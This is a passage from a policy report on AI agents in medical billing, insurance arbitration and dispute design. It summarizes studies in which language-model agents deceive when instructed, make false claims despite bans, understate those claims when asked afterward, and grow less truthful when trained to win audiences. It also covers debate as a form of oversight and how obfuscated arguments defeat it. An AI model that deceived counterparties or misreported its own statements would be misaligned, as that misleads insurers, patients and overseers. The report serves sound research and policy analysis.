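The cover stories made little difference to the rankings, which suggests the models were responding to the structure of the game. The models worked from generated lists of attributes, so the study did not test how well an AI reviewer reads a doctor's note.

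### Deception on instruction

The agents in these games could choose how honest to be. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead told one agent how to influence another. In one of their tests, two agents had to agree on a meeting time for their users. The instructed agent scored 1 for its preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for an inconvenient one or no meeting. Six models each played this role against three other agents.

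| Instruction | Got the preferred slot | No meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate fairly | 2.7% | not reported here |
| Persuade without making anything up | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |

Deception raised the average score by 0.29. Persuasion hardly changed it, because many negotiations broke down when the persuading agent rejected a compromise. In Smith and colleagues' other tests, agents sought a reviewer's approval for requests that deserved rejection. Agents told to persuade were also told not to fabricate anything, yet 57 percent of their conversations contained a false claim, compared with 3.5 percent when agents had no instruction to influence anyone.

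The success of instructed deception shows that agents can deceive, not that they are inclined to. A clinic that told its software to deceive an insurer would be committing fraud, and presumably few would put such an instruction in writing. The false claims that agents made despite a ban are more worrying for billing, because a tool that drafts appeals has a similar job whenever the underlying claim is weak. Asking the agent afterwards wouldn't reliably reveal false claims. When Smith and colleagues asked agents whether they had said anything they believed was false, Gemini 3.1 Pro acknowledged all of its false claims, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged only 18 percent.

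### Training to win

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over an audience. In the sales task, a model wrote competing pitches for a product based on its Amazon description. GPT-4o mini played twenty customers with different personalities, who chose between the pitches, and the researchers trained the model on the winning pitch. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou repeated this with campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o then compared the messages with the source material, and the table shows the percentage it flagged.

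| Problem | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

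The problems usually became more common, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Llama's social media posts were an exception and became more accurate. Relative changes make the increases look larger than they are. For example, the 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing reported in the paper's abstract is Llama's increase from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, or about three more pitches in every thousand.

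It is also unclear how much the dishonesty helped the models win. Training on winners raised Qwen's rate of misrepresentation by more than half, yet its pitches beat the untrained model's in only 50.08 percent of comparisons. Llama's training did produce more appealing pitches, which real people preferred in 520 of 925 comparisons.

Training had a larger effect in the haggling game. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to earn as much as possible, with no reward for deceiving. A trained buyer shifted the price in its favor by about 45 percent of the joint gain, and its honesty score fell by 0.35. A trained seller shifted the price in its favor by 35 or 47 percent, depending on the training method, and its honesty score fell by up to 0.72. With one method, the average price was higher than the buyer's maximum, so buyers lost money on deals they should have refused.

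When the researchers trained one model to play both roles against itself, prices mostly moved in the seller's favor instead of settling at a fair split. The agents also closed fewer deals, and in some conditions their joint gain fell by up to 14 percent of what was available. Improving both sides at once could therefore leave the pair worse off, much as in the worked example where both parties spend more on pushing the record and neither gains.

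### Markets that reward the truth

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. Three agents trade shares that pay out if the answer to a question is yes. Each has part of the information, and together they have enough to know the answer. In the easiest version, there are three signals, and the answer is yes if at least two of them are yes. If the first agent to trade sees a yes, it should push the price to 0.75, the chance that at least one of the other two signals is also yes. If the next agent also has a yes, it can infer the first agent's signal from the price and push the price to 1.

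Galanis told some agents to maximize their profit only in the current round, and others to consider how their trades would affect what others believed later. Some could also post public comments. Across 1,772 markets, neither the strategic instruction nor the comments had a statistically significant effect on how close the final price came to the truth. The puzzle's difficulty mattered much more. The typical market gave the right answer a probability of almost 1 in the two easier versions, 0.73 in a harder one, and 0.5 in the hardest, no better than a coin toss.

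The agents weren't especially candid. Their private notes averaged 83.5 words and their public comments 40, and they often withheld their signals. They revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, when a market could end, even if it then continued. But they didn't reveal more at their own last turn, when they had nothing to lose by doing so. Galanis concludes that they couldn't plan ahead, so the strategic instruction may have had no effect because they couldn't follow it. Newer models might do better. A later test with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found improvement in the three easier versions but not in the hardest.

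Even a skillful strategist might do little harm in this market, though, because traders make money by moving the price toward the right answer, and theory predicts that their information will come out whether or not they are strategic. A clinic, by contrast, earns more when Carla's visit is recorded as complex, whether or not it was. The finding supports paying people for accuracy where possible, but it gives little reason to trust agents whose pay depends on what is recorded.

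### When many agents make the same mistake

Mistakes that agents make independently tend to cancel out across a large group. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the mistakes aren't independent. It models a shared number, such as a market price, that should match a true value. In each round, the number moves by the average of the agents' actions.

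They split each action into two parts. The corrective part is proportional to the gap between the true value and the current number. If a share is worth $120 and trades at $100, this part is the buying that the $20 gap prompts. The remainder pushes the price for other reasons, such as a recent trend or a news story, and isn't necessarily a mistake.

Let σ² be the variance of one agent's remainder, ρ the average correlation between two agents' remainders, and N the number of agents. The variance of the average remainder is then

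(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as the number of agents, N, grows, but the second doesn't depend on N. Suppose σ² is 100. With 100 agents, the variance would be 1 if the remainders were independent, but 50.5 if their correlation were 0.5. At that correlation, no number of agents could bring the variance below 50.

To measure the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers per scenario, removed the part that the gap explained, and compared the remainders for all 21 pairs of models. However many models were used, a variance of 0.010 would remain, about half of a single model's 0.021. Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders, whether the researchers measured capability by a general knowledge test or by users' votes. Whether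 two models came from the same company made no significant difference, so mixing vendors may not solve the problem.

The evidence is weaker than 21 independent pairs would provide, because the pairs come from only seven models, each of which appears in six. The remainder also includes responses to analysts' views and price trends, so capable models may be correlated partly because they all interpret the same useful information correctly. And if better models have smaller remainders, the variance that never cancels could fall even as the correlation rises.

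The researchers then simulated a market whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They mixed AI traders with traders who placed random orders. As the share of AI traders rose, the price followed the true value more closely. With only AI traders, the average error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three but reacted most cautiously to each gap between the price and the true value.

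In a further simulation, every AI trader received eight comments each round, all claiming that the displayed fair value was 25 to 30 percent too high and telling traders to use a lower figure. In a market with only AI traders, the error rose to five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. 42 percent of Sonnet's orders moved the price toward the true value, compared with 100 percent when the comments were neutral and mixed.

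These simulations show that agreement between agents helps when their shared information is right and hurts when it is wrong. They don't show that capability caused the damage, because the agents followed the same false advice, and Ross and colleagues didn't vary the number of agents to test the formula.

### Could billing software share its errors?

In an appendix, Ross and colleagues apply their framework to medical billing. The shared number is the general level of billing, and its true value is the level that accurate coding and valid denials would produce. Providers' agents push billing up and payers' agents push it down. Part of this is corrective, because providers' agents repair undercoding and payers' agents remove overbilling. The rest includes exploiting ambiguous rules and reacting to phrases that don't reflect the care. If many providers' agents learned the same link between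 certain phrases and higher payment, their errors would add up, and payers' agents trained on those claims might learn to deny more aggressively.

This application to billing is untested. Ross and colleagues present no billing data or experiments, and they say it is an open question whether the same pattern arises outside their simulated markets.

The framework also tracks only the average level of billing, which can be right while most individual records are wrong. But an error that affects every visit equally can be easier to correct than many different errors, because auditing a sample of visits could reveal it.

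A shared error that affects only some visits is harder to spot. Suppose the software at 1,000 clinics treats any mention of stable high blood pressure as a problem that the doctor addressed. Each clinic bills one visit like Carla's at level 4 instead of level 3, and an insurer paying Medicare's rates loses $40,420 in total. Cigna's method of looking for doctors who bill more than their peers wouldn't find the error, because the peers make it too. If the insurer's reviewing model made the same error, it would approve all 1,000 claims.

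### Law, audits and repeat dealings

The bargaining agents had no memory of earlier trades, whereas an insurer may deal with the same clinic for years. If it audits some of the clinic's claims, it can learn how inflated the others are likely to be, as the receiver did in Hasani Balyani and colleagues' study. But that receiver knew the truth behind the messages it learned from, while an insurer learns only what its audits can establish. The senders' bias also stayed fixed in the study, while a clinic's bias can change with the next software update. The clinic also learns over time what the insurer checks.

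Legal penalties are much more serious than the lost points in Mahmud and colleagues' game. A doctor who knowingly signs a false note can face prosecution, which should discourage the outright fabrication that some models produced in that game. The bargaining agents mostly withheld information or misled with technically true statements like those in Clinic C's notes, and the law is probably less effective against these tactics.

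The experiments may also exaggerate how often ordinary billing software would mislead people. Researchers usually told the agents what they stood to gain, while a clinic may simply ask a scribe for an accurate note. If vendors train their software on which claims get paid, the results on training seem more likely to carry over. Such training would reward a successful claim whether or not it was true, as El and Zou's simulated customers did. Penalizing claims that fail an audit would probably reduce false claims about laboratory results, which an auditor can look up, but it would do much less to prevent a false claim that Carla's doctor discussed her blood pressure.

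## Which ways of settling disputes keep AI advocates honest?

AI agents that mislead each other when nobody checks may be more honest if disputes are settled in a way that makes misleading claims unprofitable. Debate before a judge can expose a false argument, as long as both sides argue from evidence that neither can alter. Final-offer arbitration should bring the two sides' figures closer, but it has not done so in US disputes over surprise medical bills. Filing fees can discourage weak disputes, though they also discourage small ones. Tools that settle a question before anyone files a claim may prevent many disputes, but they give a lot of power to whoever sets them up.

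### Debate before a judge

In *AI Safety via Debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems defend different answers to a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the winner, and training rewards each system for winning. The proposal rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

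The judge doesn't need to check the whole argument, because the debaters can narrow their disagreement to one step. Suppose the clinic's AI argues that Carla's visit was level 4 because her note lists two stable chronic illnesses. The insurer's AI replies that an illness counts only if the doctor evaluated or treated it at the visit. The clinic's AI must point to a line in the note that shows this, and the best it can find is "Hypertension, stable. Continues lisinopril." If the clinic bears the burden of proof, the judge can decide on level 3 after reading only that line and the rule.

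Irving and colleagues tested a very simple version of debate with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each picture. It named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time when shown six random pixels, and 88.9 percent of the time when two debaters who saw the whole picture chose the six. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but couldn't misreport them.

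In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate on questions about long stories. Only the debaters had read the story, but a program marked which of their quotations appeared in it. Human judges chose the correct answer from two options 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 76 and 48 percent. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate. In El and Zou's experiments, by contrast, models trained to win over customers usually misrepresented products more, but no opponent answered their pitches and nobody marked which statements were genuine.

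*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and programming. Judges did better with a debate than with a single AI adviser that argued for a randomly assigned answer. They also did better with a debate than on their own when the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't. On the other tasks, the results of comparing debate with judges working alone were mixed.

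Medical billing resembles the favorable case in one respect, because a reviewer with little time could rely on two AI systems that have read a very long hospital record. The reviewer can check step by step whether the record supports the billing code. For example, an anemia code after childbirth can depend on one blood test and one threshold, although the two sides may disagree about the threshold.

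Debating whether the record is true is much harder. Khan and colleagues could treat their story as the truth, but in a billing dispute one of the parties wrote the record. If Carla's scribe had written "blood pressure reviewed and discussed," the clinic's AI could quote that line accurately and win, unless a recording of the visit showed otherwise.

### Arguments too tangled to judge

Debate can also fail when all the evidence is genuine. A dishonest debater may build an argument with so many steps that its opponent knows something is wrong but can't find the error. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

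Suppose a hospital's AI defends an expensive diagnosis with a chain of 200 inferences from laboratory results, and one inference is wrong. If the insurer's AI challenges an inference at random, it will almost always pick a sound one and lose.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then says which probabilities are too high or too low, and the debate continues on one of the smaller claims. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't show to be wrong, and doesn't have to find the error itself.

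In the hospital's case, the estimator could rate each step as 99.5 percent likely to be right. If errors in different steps are independent, the whole chain is only about 37 percent likely to be right, even though no single step looks suspicious.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent. The most important assumption is that the argument is stable, meaning that its conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. The 200-step chain is not stable, since raising each step's probability from 99.5 to 99.9 percent would raise the whole chain's from 37 to 82 percent. An honest hospital would need a more stable argument, such as one test that establishes the diagnosis by itself. Requiring this seems reasonable for a routine bill, but some unusual patients may have a correct diagnosis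 that only a long chain of evidence supports.

### Picking one side's figure

Some disputes are about a price, so no single fact would settle them. An arbitrator who tends to split the difference gives both sides a reason to exaggerate. In final-offer arbitration, each side names a figure and the arbitrator must choose one of them, so an extreme offer is more likely to lose.

Suppose the arbitrator has a fair price in mind and picks the offer closer to it. The parties know only that this price is equally likely to be anywhere from $150 to $250. If the insurer offers $150, a doctor who asks for $250 wins half the time and gets $200 on average. A doctor who asked for $300 would win 25 percent of the time, and one who asked for $200 would win 75 percent of the time, but both would get $187.50 on average. The doctor therefore asks for $250, and by the same reasoning the insurer offers $150.

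The offers end up as far apart as the lowest and highest prices the arbitrator might consider fair. If the parties knew that the arbitrator's price lay between $190 and $210, they would offer $190 and $210 and probably settle to save the fees. So final-offer arbitration works best when both sides can predict the arbitrator fairly well.

### Arbitration of surprise medical bills

The US No Surprises Act, passed in 2020, protects patients from unexpected bills when, for example, an emergency doctor is outside their insurer's network. The doctor and the insurer must settle the price between themselves. They have 30 business days to negotiate, and then either can start final-offer arbitration before a government-certified firm.

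The government originally projected about 17,000 disputes a year, according to *Judge dismisses another No Surprises lawsuit from Elevance* (Becker's Payer Issues). The 2025 total was about 150 times that. The table combines annual totals from *Interim Report on the Cooling Off Period* (CMS, 2026), half-year figures from *Supplemental Background on Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Public Use Files* (CMS), and earlier win rates from *The No Surprises Act IDR Process* (Center on Health Insurance Reforms).

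| Period | Disputes started | Share of decisions that providers won |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 (from April) | 200,184 | not listed |
| 2023 | 679,317 | 81% |
| 2024 | 1,463,868 | 85% |
| January to June 2025 | 1,186,812 | 88% |
| July to December 2025 | 1,372,563 | 85% |

The offers haven't moved closer together either. In the second half of 2025, the winning offer exceeded the benchmark in about 87 percent of decisions. The benchmark, known as the qualifying payment amount, is the insurer's median contracted price for the service in that area. In a study cited by Becker's Payer Issues, the median award rose from 327 percent of the benchmark in 2023 to 459 percent in 2024.

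A Wall Street Journal analysis, reported by Healthcare Dive (2026), put total payouts for 2025 at almost $15 billion, more than six times what the same care would have cost in-network. Atta (2026) reports in *No Surprises Act Arbitration Added $8.39B in 2025 Plan Obligations* that arbitration added an estimated $8.39 billion to what employers' health plans alone owed that year.

Insurers' own offers may explain much of providers' win rate, which insurers treat as proof that the system is broken. CMS notes that insurers often base their offers on the benchmark, while providers often use past payments. Suppose the arbitrators' fair prices range from $250 to $350, and the insurer keeps offering $150. A provider that asks for $350 will win almost every time, because nearly every price in that range is closer to $350 than to $150. If the insurer offered $250 instead, each side would win half the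 disputes and the average payment would fall from $350 to $300.

Arbitrators' idea of a fair price may also keep rising. If providers base their offers on past payments, including earlier awards, they can use one high award to justify the next. The Niskanen Center, a policy research organization, argues that the system lets providers win higher amounts year after year because it doesn't tie awards to a reasonable benchmark. Both explanations fit the figures, and insurers could be making low offers while awards keep rising.

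The insurer calculates the benchmark, which is itself open to dispute. In August 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that insurers can't include "ghost rates", contracted prices for services a provider doesn't perform, or leave out bonus payments. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *5th Circuit strikes down No Surprises billing benchmark in win for providers*, expects the ruling to raise payouts further. Tying awards more tightly to the benchmark would give insurers more reason to understate it.

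The parties should at least learn from awards what to expect, which should help them settle later disputes. To encourage this, the law makes the party that started a dispute wait 90 days before starting another with the same opponent over the same or a similar service. CMS says it is unclear whether the wait has reduced disputes. It has also created a new ground for objection, and opponents object to 11 percent of disputes because they say the wait hasn't ended.

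If one side fails to submit an offer or pay its fees, the arbitrator must choose the other side's figure without comparing offers. This happened in roughly 195,000 decisions in the second half of 2025, or 17 percent of the total, and providers won 90 percent of them. An insurer that can't keep up with the volume of disputes may therefore pay an inflated price that no arbitrator considered fair.

### Automated filing

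A party filing for arbitration must attest that its dispute qualifies, which is a question of fact. In the second half of 2025, opponents challenged the eligibility of 42 percent of disputes. Arbitrators found 19 percent ineligible, down from 69 percent in the first half of 2022. *No Surprises Act IDR Disputes* (DeFreitas, 2025) reports that insurers' trade groups put the true ineligible share at about 39 percent.

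Insurers have a reason to overstate the problem, but arbitrators may also miss some ineligible disputes. CMS's *Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Operations Final Rule* (2026) acknowledges that arbitration firms often receive no pay for checking eligibility. A firm paid only when a dispute goes ahead has some reason to let it proceed.

A few companies start most of the disputes. The largest three, HaloMD, Team Health and SCP Health, accounted for about 38 percent in the second half of 2025. HaloMD, a billing intermediary that handles disputes for doctors and hospitals, advertises its "AI-driven infrastructure" and charges clients only when they get paid.

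In May 2025, Blue Cross Blue Shield Healthcare Plan of Georgia sued HaloMD and two groups of doctors. The insurer alleged that they had falsely attested to eligibility, used AI to flood the system, and sometimes asked for more than the doctors had originally billed. HaloMD had started more than 134,000 disputes in the last six months of 2024, over 700 a day. The insurer said the defendants had won nearly $6 million in improper awards from it. Its *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that HaloMD supplied the automation and AI that let the scheme run "at scale".

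HaloMD (2025) told the court that the suit was "wholly meritless". In a press release, the company called it a smear campaign by an insurer that had underpaid doctors for years.

Judge Thomas Thrash dismissed the case in July 2026. He held that the court couldn't re-examine eligibility because the arbitrators had already decided it in each case (Healthcare Dive, *Judge tosses another No Surprises lawsuit against HaloMD*, 2026). He also thought a vast conspiracy highly improbable and found it plausible that the insurer made "lowball offers" to increase its profits. The insurer's parent company, Elevance, plans to appeal.

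Courts in California and Texas had dismissed similar suits that spring. In the California case, another Elevance company alleged that about 47 percent of more than 1,500 disputes were ineligible, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *California judge dismisses Elevance's No Surprises Act lawsuit against HaloMD*. A court filing, *Defendants Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026), shows that a suit in Ohio was still open in July.

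HaloMD uses AI and files very many disputes. Courts dismissed the cases mainly because their power to review arbitration is limited, so the dismissals don't settle whether HaloMD knowingly filed ineligible disputes. If those rulings stand, the arbitrator's first check is usually the only real test of whether a filer's attestation is true, and a single arbitration firm may have to make thousands of these checks.

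The government is trying to make that check easier. Under the 2026 rules, insurers must use standard codes to tell providers whether a claim falls under the federal process, and arbitrators must decide eligibility within five business days. In November, the government unveiled a central platform for tracking disputes (Vaidya, 2026, *Feds unveil portal to track No Surprises disputes*). The same month, it refused to recertify two arbitration firms (Casolo, 2026, *Feds deny recertification to 2 No Surprises arbitrators*).

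### What a filing fee keeps out

In June 2026, the government cut the administrative fee for these arbitrations from $115 to $15 per party for each dispute. Both sides pay this fee, which discourages small disputes. The losing side also pays the arbitrator's fee, which discourages parties from pursuing weak cases.

Let G be what a party gains by winning, p its chance of winning, f the administrative fee, h the cost of preparing the case, and F the arbitrator's fee, which the loser pays. The dispute is worth bringing if

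pG > f + h + (1 − p)F.

The table shows how large G must be for a strong case (an 85 percent chance of winning) and a weak one (30 percent). The preparation costs and arbitrators' fees are hypothetical.

| Administrative fee | Preparation | Arbitrator's fee | Strong case worth bringing above | Weak case worth bringing above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $115 | $50, by hand | $400, loser pays | $265 | $1,483 |
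| $15 | $50, by hand | $400, loser pays | $147 | $1,150 |
| $15 | $2, with AI | $400, loser pays | $91 | $990 |
| $15 | $2, with AI | $400, shared equally | $255 | $723 |
| $15 | $2, with AI | $4, loser pays | $21 | $66 |

Lower fees and cheaper preparation make many more disputes worth bringing. Most of these additional disputes could have merit, especially among small claims. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) thinks the old fee may have shut out small practices, rural hospitals, and specialties with inexpensive services, such as radiology and emergency medicine.

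It didn't shut out those specialties as a whole, since emergency care made up 52 percent of decisions in late 2025 and radiology another 15 percent. Large filers have an advantage because they can combine similar claims into one dispute. The new rules allow up to 50 items per dispute, which cuts the administrative fee to as little as 30 cents per item, while a small practice with a single claim pays the full $15.

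Making the loser pay the arbitrator's fee helps separate strong cases from weak ones. Compared with sharing a $400 fee equally, it lowers the threshold for the strong case from $255 to $91 and raises the threshold for the weak one from $723 to $990. But a small practice may not want to risk $400 even when the odds are good, whereas a company with thousands of disputes can rely on its average result. An intermediary that charges only for wins can take over some of that risk, which is an advantage of HaloMD's kind of business.

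A low fee can also make it profitable to file a dispute that doesn't qualify. Suppose an ineligible dispute over $200 has a one in four chance of getting past the eligibility check, and the filer then wins 85 percent of the time. Filing brings in an average of $42.50. If the filer pays the arbitrator's $400 fee only after losing on the merits, the expected cost is $132 with the old administrative fee but only $32 with the new one. An extra $20 charge for failing the eligibility check would raise that to $47 and make the dispute unprofitable. Filers with eligible disputes would pay nothing extra unless the arbitrator wrongly ruled them ineligible.

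### If the arbitrator is also an AI

An AI arbitrator could cut the arbitrator's fee to a few dollars, as in the last row of the table. If it also handled disputes over the level of a visit, Dan's doctor, who has a strong case for the $40.42 that the insurer withheld, would now find that case worth bringing. Carla's clinic has a weak case over the same amount and would not bring it, because $40.42 is below the clinic's threshold of $66.

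This depends on whether the arbitrator can tell the two cases apart. If a well-written argument raised the clinic's chance of winning from 30 to 60 percent, its threshold would fall to $31, and it would file too. Clinics could also rehearse their arguments on a copy of the arbitrator, as tax filers might test returns against a model of the audit rule, though a human arbitrator is harder to rehearse against.

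In disputes over prices, the same predictability could be useful. If both sides could estimate the AI's fair price to within a few dollars, their offers should converge and most disputes would settle. But if that price depended on how the parties described the service, they would compete over descriptions instead of offers. An AI arbitrator would therefore be safest where it decides from data that neither side wrote, such as a table of past market prices. Any error in its valuation would then affect every similar dispute, so someone would have to compare a sample of its decisions with those of independent experts.

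### Mediation or a complaints court

A mediator can also prevent misconduct instead of judging it afterwards. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) compared eight sets of rules in a simulated market. Eighteen agents, all using DeepSeek-V3, each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. They bartered, and an agent could take its partner's goods without delivering its own. The researchers told the agents to care only about their own gains, and later added programs that always cheated.

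Under one set of rules, two agents could hand a trade to a mediator, which carried it out so that neither could cheat. Under another, a victim could pay a fee to file a complaint. An agent found guilty of cheating paid a penalty, part of which went to the victim. Anyone who filed an invalid complaint paid a fine.

| Rules | Honest agents' total gain over 200 rounds |
|---|---|
| Mediation | 1,556 |
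| Freedom to cut ties with cheats | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator with fines and suspensions | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 1,209 |
| Binding contracts | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Complaints court | 852 |
| Paying to punish others | 685 |

Honest agents did worse with a complaints court than with no formal rules. Ng and Shen attribute this to the filing fee and the risk of a fine, which discouraged victims from complaining. The comparison is only suggestive, because it used one model and ran each set of rules once.

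The mediator also had a much easier job than a billing arbitrator. It made sure that both sides delivered what they had agreed, and never had to decide whether a statement was true. Ensuring delivery would help with one complaint about surprise-bill arbitration, which is that many doctors receive their awards late or not at all, according to the American Medical Association, quoted in Axios. If the insurer had to deposit the disputed money with a third party before the decision, the winner wouldn't have to chase it. But the deposit wouldn't help anyone decide what happened at Carla's visit.

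### Agreeing before the claim exists

Real-time approval tools are meant to settle treatment requests while the patient is still with the doctor. According to the Peterson Health Technology Institute, they compare the patient's record with the insurer's rules and either approve the treatment or identify what is missing. If a doctor requests 18 sessions of physical therapy and the guideline supports 12, the tool can offer immediate approval for 12 and list what the doctor would have to show to get the rest.

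The timing gives both sides better evidence. If a tool alerted Carla's doctor during the visit that the note didn't support level 4, the doctor could still examine her blood pressure treatment, or decide that it wasn't necessary and accept level 3. A week later, the clinic could only change the wording of the note. But a busy doctor might click "reviewed" without reviewing anything, and the prompt would then have shown the doctor which false statement to make.

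Optum Rx, which manages drug benefits, tested a tool of this kind with Cleveland Clinic, a large hospital system. The self-reported results were 88 percent fewer appeals and 68 percent fewer denials caused by missing information. This was only one pilot, and the Peterson institute cautions that such tools are still narrow and hard to scale. More than 5,000 procedures need advance approval from at least one of four major insurers, but only 3 percent need it from all four. A tool that works for one insurer may therefore be of little use for another.

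The drop in denials for missing information is plausible, since a tool that flags a missing test result should prevent them. The drop saves work even if no decision changes. But neither figure shows that the decisions became more accurate. Appeals would also fall if doctors stopped requesting treatments that the tool discouraged, including some their patients needed.

So it matters who owns the tool and who can adjust it. Optum Rx belongs to UnitedHealth Group, which also owns one of the largest US insurers. An insurer that controlled such a tool could set it to approve 10 sessions immediately instead of 12. Doctors in a hurry would accept 10, and without a formal refusal there would be no denial to appeal or count. A hospital that controlled the tool could adjust it the other way, for example by having it suggest every diagnosis that would raise the payment but none that would lower it.

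A neutral owner would help, but it would still need income from one side or both. Workshop participants suggested that insurers publish their medical rules in a form that software can read and give clear reasons for each decision. This would let a hospital's AI check whether the tool had applied the rules correctly. The tool should also record the doctor's original request, because the difference between 18 sessions and 12 would otherwise be lost. Before each new version went into use, both sides could run a fixed set of past cases through it to see whom the changes favored.

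## Which payment and record-keeping rules reduce the gain from distortion?

At Medicare's rates, a level 4 visit pays $40.42 more than a level 3 visit, so Carla's clinic and her insurer have a reason to dispute the code. Arbitration and debate only decide who gets that money. Other rules take effect before a dispute starts, by making the payment depend less on the code, preserving evidence that neither side wrote, or making false entries expensive. Most of the support for these rules is theoretical, and each one encourages a new kind of distortion.

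### Paying less for what people can shape

In their 2021 paper, Frankel and Kartik ask how strongly a decision maker should react to data that people can manipulate. If we apply their model to billing, the payer pays a flat amount plus a weight times the recorded severity. The best weight would be 1 if nobody manipulated the record. Once claimants start to inflate it, each recorded unit indicates less than one unit of true severity, so the payer lowers the weight. Claimants then inflate less, the payer re-estimates the weight, and it eventually settles at 0.68 in Frankel and Kartik's numerical example.

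The most accurate rule uses an even lower weight, 0.59. A weight of 0.68 makes the best use of the data the payer has, so lowering it slightly does almost no harm. Lowering it also gives claimants less reason to manipulate, which improves the data.

The same method works for the earlier example of two-sided pushing. After AI doubled the strength of everyone's tools, hospital groups' records settled 8 too high and small practices' records settled 8 too low. The table assumes that a unit of true severity should earn $1 and that the flat amount keeps the average payment correct.

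| Paid per recorded unit | Average squared error in payment | Extra pay for a patient 10 units sicker | Spending on pushing, per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 64 | $10.00 | $12.00 |
| $0.74 (where re-estimating settles) | 26 | $7.40 | $6.57 |
| $0.65 (most accurate) | 24 | $6.50 | $5.07 |
| $0 (flat payment) | 100 | $0 | $0 |

Most of the improvement comes from re-estimating. The last step, from $0.74 to $0.65, adds little and requires a promise that is hard to keep, because at a weight of $0.65 the payer would see that each recorded unit reflects about 0.79 units of true severity and be tempted to raise the weight again. Frankel and Kartik show that the promise can be worth much more if the best manipulators tend to be the least deserving.

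The third column shows the new distortion. A clinic now receives only $6.50 more for a patient who is 10 units sicker than average, so it has a reason to avoid very sick patients.

A payer could make payment depend less on codes by merging payment levels. If Medicare paid $115.40 for both level 3 and level 4, the average of the two current rates, Carla's clinic would gain nothing by claiming level 4. But Dan's doctor would lose $20.21 on every visit like his. The remaining gaps between levels would also widen. Moving a visit from the merged level to level 5 would add $76.99, compared with $56.78 from level 4 now.

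Paying doctors by time removes the reward for an extra diagnosis, and doctors can already use time to set a visit's billing level. But it rewards slow visits. A recording can measure how long the conversation lasted, but it can't verify any work the doctor says she did alone that evening.

Paying by treatment would stop a hospital from profiting from an anemia code when it treated no anemia. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association wants payment to more closely match the care hospitals deliver. But if the extra money depended on a transfusion, a hospital that correctly treated mild anemia with iron would get none of it. A doctor who was unsure about a transfusion would also have a financial reason to give one, and an unnecessary transfusion can hurt the patient, which is worse than the money wasted on a false code.

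A single payment for a whole course of care, or for each person for a year, doesn't depend on the level at which each visit is billed, but it rewards clinics for choosing healthy patients and doing little for them. Payers can correct for this by paying more for sicker people, but then payment depends on the recorded diagnoses, as it does in Medicare Advantage.

Medicare's latest changes don't clearly make payment depend less on the billing code. In July, CMS (2026) proposed replacing a flat add-on for complex office visits with a 16 percent increase in the visit's price. At 2026 prices, that would widen the gap between levels 3 and 4 from $40.42 to $46.89 for visits with the add-on. *Medicare's final 2027 fee schedule cuts pay* (Littrell, 2026) reports that the final rule changes how practices bill the add-on and introduces new visit modifiers on January 1. The rule also includes a 20 percent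 reduction for same-day visits, which may encourage some practices to spread services over several days.

### A standard that expects exaggeration

A payer could also assume that claimants will exaggerate and set a stricter standard to allow for it. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) study tests whose inputs people can falsify, such as emissions tests that carmakers beat with hidden software. They find that the best test sets a stricter standard than the tester wants and lets those who deserve to pass falsify their inputs to meet it.

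Suppose a payer wants to add $1,000 for each patient whose true severity is at least 50 on a scale of 0 to 100, and each point of exaggeration costs a hospital $100. If the payer requires a recorded score of at least 50, hospitals will exaggerate the scores of patients between 40 and 50. If it requires at least 60, a hospital can afford to raise a patient's score from 50 to 60, but raising one from below 50 would cost more than $1,000. The payer then adds the $1,000 for only the right patients, although many of the recorded scores are false.

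This is wasteful, since a hospital spends $900 to collect $1,000 for a patient whose true score is 51. It is also unfair to an honest hospital, which loses the money for every patient whose true score is between 50 and 59. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) notes that participants avoid this burden under rules that let nobody gain by falsifying, and it discusses later work by Perez-Richet and Skreta on such rules.

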